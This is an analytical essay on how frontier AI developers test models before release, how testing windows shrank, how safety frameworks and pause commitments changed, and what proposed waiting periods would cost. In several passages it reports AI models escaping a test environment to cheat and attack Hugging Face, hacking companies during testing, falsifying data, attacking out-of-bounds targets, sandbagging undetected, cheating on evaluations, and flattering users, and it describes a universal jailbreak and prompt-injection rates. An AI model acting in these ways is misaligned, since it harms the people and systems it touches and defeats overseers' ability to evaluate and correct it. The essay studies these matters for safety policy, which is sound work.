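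In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight sources among OpenAI's staff and outside testers, that the company had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI was then preparing to release o3, a reasoning model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester blamed growing demand for the technology, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and denied compromising on safety.

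Later records are more precise because outside evaluators began to publish dates. miclchen collected many of these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Others come from the Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and METR's summaries of its work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026).

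| Release | Model | Tester | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI and outside testers | About six months | TechBriefly |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Mostly a single week | miclchen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2025 | o3 | Outside testers | Days | The Decoder |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Access from four weeks before release | METR |
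| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | One week, with an early snapshot | miclchen |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days, with two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Ten business days | METR |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days, with a near-final version | OpenAI |
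| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Length unknown; findings on an early snapshot date from 47 days before release | METR |

The nine testing windows of known length since 2025 have a median of one week. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted more than three weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

The figures overstate the fall from six months, because the GPT-4 figure covers everything OpenAI and its testers did, while each later figure covers one outside group. Even a single release can have both long and short testing times. Outside red teamers had several months with GPT-4o in 2024, but *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed the tests required by its safety framework into one week. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

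The time outside evaluators had for testing shows no clear trend after early 2025. The shortest window is one of the most recent, but METR had about twice as long with Mythos 5.1 as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sample is small, covers only two companies, and is probably skewed, since an evaluator who had too little time has more reason to mention it.

New models now come out so often that a six-month test of one would end after its successor was released. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A six-month test of Mythos 5 that began at its launch would have ended in December, when both newer versions were already out. If each version differs only a little from the last, a shorter test may be enough, because most of the earlier findings still apply. That reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra, the model Apollo had for three days.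 OpenAI considers it the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### What testers could do in the time

Apollo spent its three days looking for deception and sabotage, and on two of those days it could run the model in bulk and read its reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run only 100 trials of Astra, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Computing power evidently gave Apollo some of what extra days might have.

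At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Running the same test many more times would not have resolved that doubt. Designing a test that the model doesn't recognise takes people and time.

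METR had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although it tested the final checkpoint. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. More testing time would have helped only if METR had used it to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

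The most worrying gap in the record is that testers who find a fault may not get to check the repair. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A later launch would have given the institute another chance to do so.

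Companies also use models before anyone outside has seen them. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the Astra card, cites OpenAI's account of a newer model whose training began on 28 August 2026. Four days after training began, OpenAI set a swarm of 10,000 copies to work on a famous mathematics problem, which they solved. The commentary argues that nobody could have known by then whether such a model was aligned. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that Astra-based models had to pass before wide internal use, but outside evaluators would not have begun testing that early.

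Testing can be dangerous. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and that Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that missing safeguards and too little red teaming were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, which he did not name. Haste may have contributed, but evaluators also turn safeguards off deliberately to learn what a model can do without them. Those tests needed better containment, and more testing without it would have added to the danger.

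### Late cards and falling scores

Outsiders can judge a company's testing only if the company reports it in time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short counterpart to a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. DeepSeek published a detailed technical paper with its R1 model in January 2025, but a full safety evaluation did not appear until the paper's *Nature* version that September.

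OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI itself decides which models count as "frontier", and therefore which releases the promise covers. Omitting the card may have done little harm if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than its predecessors, but the card would have been the place to show that.

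Stanford HAI's 2026 *AI Index* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition used some new questions and added developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI scored 14, which by itself lowered the average. The transparency index also covers much besides safety, including training data and computing power, which a company may keep secret to stop rivals from copying its work.

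Some recent cards include findings that reflect poorly on the companies' own models. OpenAI reported in its Astra card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that, when told to underperform on tests without getting caught, it could usually do so. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. These disclosures suggest that competition has not stopped the two companies from publishing bad news, at least when they can still release the model.

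The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

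### Who gets access

AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In one version of the test, it did so in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so these figures don't measure how often the released product would carry them out.

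Later that month, the institute reportedly lost this kind of access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If these accounts are right, the institute lost access because the US government wanted to examine the models first, and commercial pressure had little to do with it. However, the companies launched without waiting for the question to be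 settled, which they could do because the testing arrangement is voluntary.

That same autumn, other evaluators gained much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

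Embedded evaluators don't have to fit all their work into the week before a launch. METR's Mythos 5.1 assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, METR was directing readers to a separate assessment based on far more internal information. METR had argued in June that without such access, outsiders could not tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had only learned to evade monitoring. The arrangements are too new to have a track record, and the companies can presumably decline to renew them.

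### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies wrote their safety frameworks partly to limit their own later choices. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, barred the release of any model that posed more than a medium risk once safeguards were in place. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 version allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new rule may be no looser in practice, since the old limit also applied after safeguards, but it replaces a named risk level with a judgement.

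The same version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This is partly right, because refusing a dangerous request protects few people if another chatbot will answer it. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of such requests and the rival's stop 60%. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 61%, and only the company's own estimate of the overall risk would prevent it. If every developer adopted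 such a clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to nearly the level of the least careful one.

OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but the launch tested the framework in another way. Under the 2025 text, the company had to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI reports that, once it suspected Astra might reach that level, it encrypted the model's checkpoints, tightened access, extended monitoring and paused work that did not comply. It released the model about six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The framework therefore restricted the company's work, at least for a while, but OpenAI's own leaders decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

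In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In its original 2023 policy, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said the science of testing was too unsettled to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done little to bind the whole industry.

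Anthropic now publishes regular reports on its models' risks instead of committing to a pause, and it explained the change from "very low" to "low" in one of them. The old policy might not have required a pause at that level either, but outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had kept its word. A risk report gives them much less to check.

Anthropic's argument fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, but rivals in that model can also hold back together if each expects the other to. Public promises are one way to create that expectation, so withdrawing its promise may make rivals more likely to race, even if doing so was a reasonable response to rivals who were already racing.

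### Accounts from staff and critics

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. When Obsolete asked about the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI pointed to its updated framework.

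On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If researchers keep quiet, a company loses an early warning of safety problems, whoever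 is right about the dismissals.

Signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitments. Their newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have all shared the same view of the problem. Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. That argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out.

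These accounts reveal more about what happened inside the companies than system cards do. But the people who gave them have grievances or strong convictions, and those replying for the companies have a lot of money at stake. The accounts and replies are most useful where they agree. In 2025, for example, the anonymous testers and OpenAI's spokespeople agreed that testing had become much shorter, but disagreed about whether it had become worse.

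### The case for moving quickly

Defenders of fast releases can argue that automation fits more safety testing into less time. Before the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which 10,000 chips could finish in about three days. For Astra, the company also replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's real coding tasks and counted how often the model misbehaved. GPT-4's testers had nothing comparable. OpenAI's framework now relies on automated tests for every covered release and reserves slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence.

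Commercial motives can also favour safety. Businesses that let an AI agent read their email need it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the messages, so a company selling agents to banks would want to prevent these attacks even without regulation. On OpenAI's internal tests, the share of such attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra.

Sometimes a fast release makes a product less convenient to use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company had set Fable 5's safeguards to err on the side of caution so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards diverted some harmless requests to a weaker model, and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By September, Anthropic had reduced the number of false alarms. Releasing a more annoying product and improving it later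 is much better for the public than releasing a more dangerous one.

Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so each month of delay would leave defenders with worse tools. Sales also pay for safety work. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power, and a laboratory without customers could not easily afford that.

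The argument for gradual release is that tests miss some faults. OpenAI (2023) said that releasing models in stages had improved its safety work. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Standard tests had revealed nothing wrong, but users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company then began testing for sycophancy before release.

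These points are true, but they cover only part of safety practice. Automated tests are best at finding more examples of known kinds of fault. Customers pay for resistance to hidden instructions, but few would pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon. Companies also don't automatically spend revenue on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received close to that amount before OpenAI disbanded it.

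The GPT-4o episode also gives less support to gradual release than it first appears to, because people had noticed a problem before the launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) acknowledges that some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users, and launched the model.

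Gradual release works best when each stage is long enough to learn from. OpenAI continued to test GPT-5.6 during a limited preview. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days can reveal a crash or a common jailbreak, but not much about users' dependence on the model or an attacker who waits for wider access.

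### How much commercial pressure explains

The link to competition is clearest in the safety frameworks, because the companies stated it themselves. OpenAI included a clause about rivals, and Anthropic cited rivals when it dropped its pause commitments. Either company might have wanted more freedom anyway and used rivals as a respectable excuse, but that would still be a commercial motive.

The cause of shorter testing is harder to establish. Several people involved blamed competition, and OpenAI's framework cites a "faster cadence of model deployment" as a reason to automate testing. But automation, smaller steps between models and experience from earlier tests would have shortened the work even without competition. If competitive pressure alone determined how long outside testers had, that time should have kept shrinking as revenues and competition grew after early 2025. It has not clearly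 done so, though it may already have been too short to shrink much further.

The deeper access for embedded evaluators is evidence against the commercial explanation. So is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pull a planned release over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). But both came after serious public incidents, when a reputation for carelessness had become bad for business. The same commercial interest that shortens testing can evidently lengthen it once customers and governments are watching.

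A fair measurement would compare launches that had a rival close behind with launches that did not, following Hill and Stein's approach to proteins. Researchers would need the release date planned when testing began, the actual release date, and the hours each evaluator had with each version. Companies could include all of these in system cards with almost no extra work.

Even exact testing dates would not show what companies did with the findings. AISI found Astra's attacks before its release, some of OpenAI's own testers sensed GPT-4o's flattery, and AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. In each case, people noticed the problem before launch, and the company still launched on schedule or soon after, relying on filters, favourable test scores or a repair that AISI had not been able to verify. More time would have given those testers more to report, but it would not have given them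 the power to stop the launch.

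## Deliberate slowdowns and proposed waiting periods

Outside testers can't stop a launch, but developers can delay their own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026 for safety reasons. Their experience gives some idea of what developers lose by being cautious, which matters because a growing number of proposals would make delays compulsory.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability and that the company was pausing any work on it that did not meet stricter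 security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research due to move first.

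OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. The one figure it published is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run a model) that it covers, though the share varies a lot between tasks. Staff are expected to pause an activity if a monitor flags it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. Before the summer, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and inference in which models used tools.

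OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its 7 August announcement about the model's cyber abilities. By then, it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. It also reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a group of testers. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the launch was delayed. If the 7 August finding was the only cause, the delay was at most 27 days.

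The slowdown didn't stop new training for long. On 28 August, OpenAI began training the model that would soon solve a famous mathematics problem, though this may or may not have been the run on hold. Demand also stayed high. In September, the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When computing is that scarce, running monitors reduces the capacity available to customers.

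### Anthropic's delays

By mid-2026, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the general public for at least four months. In June it released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios the launch was "deliberately more conservative".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two more delays. The company would postpone its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

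In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should be better than one started in November. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost Anthropic much. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

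### What has to wait, and from when

Calls for a wider slowdown had been growing since the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

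The proposals differ in what they hold back. A US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that officials had completed the framework and would invite companies to take part. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could presumably give the government only three. The developer can also use the model internally while the government tests it.

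In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. This rule by itself would not stop the company from selling the model or using it for other work in the meantime.

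Under the broader rule that annawang favours on LessWrong, a company would have to wait at least ten calendar days, possibly rising to 90, before using a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The waiting period would start when the company filed the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. The auditor could then check that the company was using the same model it had tested. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

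Under this rule, a developer could continue training during the wait. annawang considered pausing training too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research methods would also keep improving during the pause, so progress could jump once training resumed.

The longest of these periods, proposed by the AI Futures Project, would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish such a lag from a freeze, which bars every model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Under a lag, researchers eventually get the better model. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a third policy, a cap on the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable, because it would slow progress immediately. Ideally,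 they would combine the cap with a lag or freeze.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days.

| Proposal | Length | What has to wait | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Public release, if the company agrees | When the government gets access |
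| Anthropic's own experiment | 14 days | Using the model to improve future ones | End of training |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Using a much stronger model to improve future ones | End of training |
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Filing of the hash |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | Using the model in AI research | Training of the model |
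| Patel | 90 days | Using the model to build its successor | Public release |

OpenAI has emphasized conditions more than fixed waiting periods. In September, it asked governments for "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and on 30 November it proposed a starting point for common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Unlike a fixed wait, which ends on a set date whatever the tests have found, a condition holds until someone decides that the evidence is good enough.

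### Thirty and ninety days on Anthropic's 2026 calendar

Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 came out 69 days after that. Suppose Anthropic had finished each model on its release date, and a rule had then barred the model from helping with AI research for either 30 or 90 days.

| Model | Released | Could help research after a 30-day wait | Could help research after a 90-day wait | Next version released |
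|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 July | 7 September | 1 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 1 October | 30 November | 9 November |

With a 30-day wait, Anthropic's researchers could have used Mythos 5 for 54 days of work on Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 for 39 days of work on Mythos 5.2. With a 90-day wait, they could not have used either model to build its immediate successor. They would have had Mythos 5 only for the last 63 days of work on Mythos 5.2, two versions later.

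In practice the waiting rule would have caused less delay, because developers finish models before they release them. METR's findings on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 date from 47 days before the model's release. A 30-day waiting period starting then would have ended 17 days before the release, and a 90-day period would have ended 43 days after it.

The result also depends on which models the rule covers. If Mythos 5.1 was too small an improvement to count, the relevant gap is the 153 days from Mythos 5 to 5.2, easily long enough for a 90-day wait. OpenAI took 392 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, with several smaller releases between them. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. The rule on LessWrong prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so the small steps add up.

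By contrast, a wait that blocked only public release would delay each model without making launches less frequent. If Anthropic had held each finished model for 90 days before launch, the launches would have come on 7 September, 30 November and 7 February, still 84 and 69 days apart.

### How much a wait slows progress

A wait before a new model can be used for research delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let a company do 20% more research a day than the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does research with the old model that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets it back ten days. This delay recurs with every new model and grows as models do more of the research.

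Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the total delay from waiting periods. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect of Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later.

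These estimates are highly uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland's estimates also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which would make it stricter than what Amodei proposed. Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

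Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the 14 days similarly, using simpler arithmetic. If humanity loses control after six more generations of Claude, and no progress happens during the waits, they delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't, and criticises it for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees from them. A law would remove that obstacle, since every American developer would have to wait.

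The most common objection to slowing down is that a delay would not bind developers in China. The seriousness of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead were six months, Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would use up about two-thirds of it. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also wants to protect the lead with tighter export controls.

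Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could last, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Foreign competition is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker objection to a 14-day delay. According to Amodei, the White House has so far taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far short of an agreement on the speed of development.

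### Time that nobody uses for testing

A waiting period gives evaluators time but doesn't ensure that they use it well. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as miclchen notes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. That is four weeks, so a 30-day wait would leave almost no time to fix any faults. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, and the ten days annawang suggests as a starting point include six to eight.

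Even four weeks of access before release can leave little time to act on an evaluation's results. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, spent three weeks evaluating it and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later.

Patel proposes letting the public do some of the testing. Users would find faults that evaluators missed, and governments could see how capable the models had become. Some people object that the companies' best models are already too dangerous to release, but Patel replies that such a model is certainly too dangerous to build its own successor. The public version could have stronger safeguards, so Anthropic could use Mythos in research as long as Fable, its public version, had been available. Brinton's simpler proposal, in *If it's not safe for the public*, is that companies should use only publicly released models for internal research.

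Both are responding to the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones available to the public. Patel expects it to widen, because preparing a public release takes legal work, safeguards and extra training that do little for a company's own research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, warns that postponing release can backfire unless the company also postpones development and internal use. This is a serious weakness of the US framework, because for up to 30 days the public would have no access to a model that its developer might already be using to build the next one.

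Patel accepts that companies should take the time they need before launch, but the rule could make them hurry their safeguards. The waiting period starts at launch, so a company that spends an extra month making a model safe for the public also has to wait an extra month before using it in research. The rule would work better alongside a separate safety check that models had to pass before release.

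### Approval rules, and who bears their cost

Some members of Congress want the government to decide when a model is ready. As of 4 December 2026, they had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if it were enacted in March 2027. If Anthropic kept up its 2026 pace, it would release about seven more versions of Mythos in those 18 months.

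If reviews are slow, an approval rule keeps a model off the market until officials decide, while a waiting period allows its release on schedule even if officials have learned nothing. A deadline for approval would limit the delay but could lead to rushed decisions, like those suspected in drug reviews.

Approval rules are also the most open to the objection that delay deprives people of benefits, because they can keep a whole model from doctors, programmers and security staff over one dangerous ability. Amodei has a personal reason to take this objection seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The 60-to-90-day rule avoids much of this delay, because people could use a new model for medicine while its developer waited to use it for AI research. The next model would then arrive somewhat later. OpenAI compromised differently when it launched Astra,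 letting most customers use the model but keeping its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Fixed costs could have that effect. If every frontier developer had to spend $50 million a year on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, Anthropic would spend about 0.3% of its annualised revenue of $19 billion in early 2026, but a company with revenue of $400 million would spend 12.5%. Monitoring is less of a problem for small developers, because its cost rises with the amount of computing they monitor.

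The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a small company that was still catching up might never face it. A leading company might still welcome the rule if it also held back a close rival. But in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they have complied with the new rules. A company looking for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by charging developers for audits and evaluators in proportion to their revenue.
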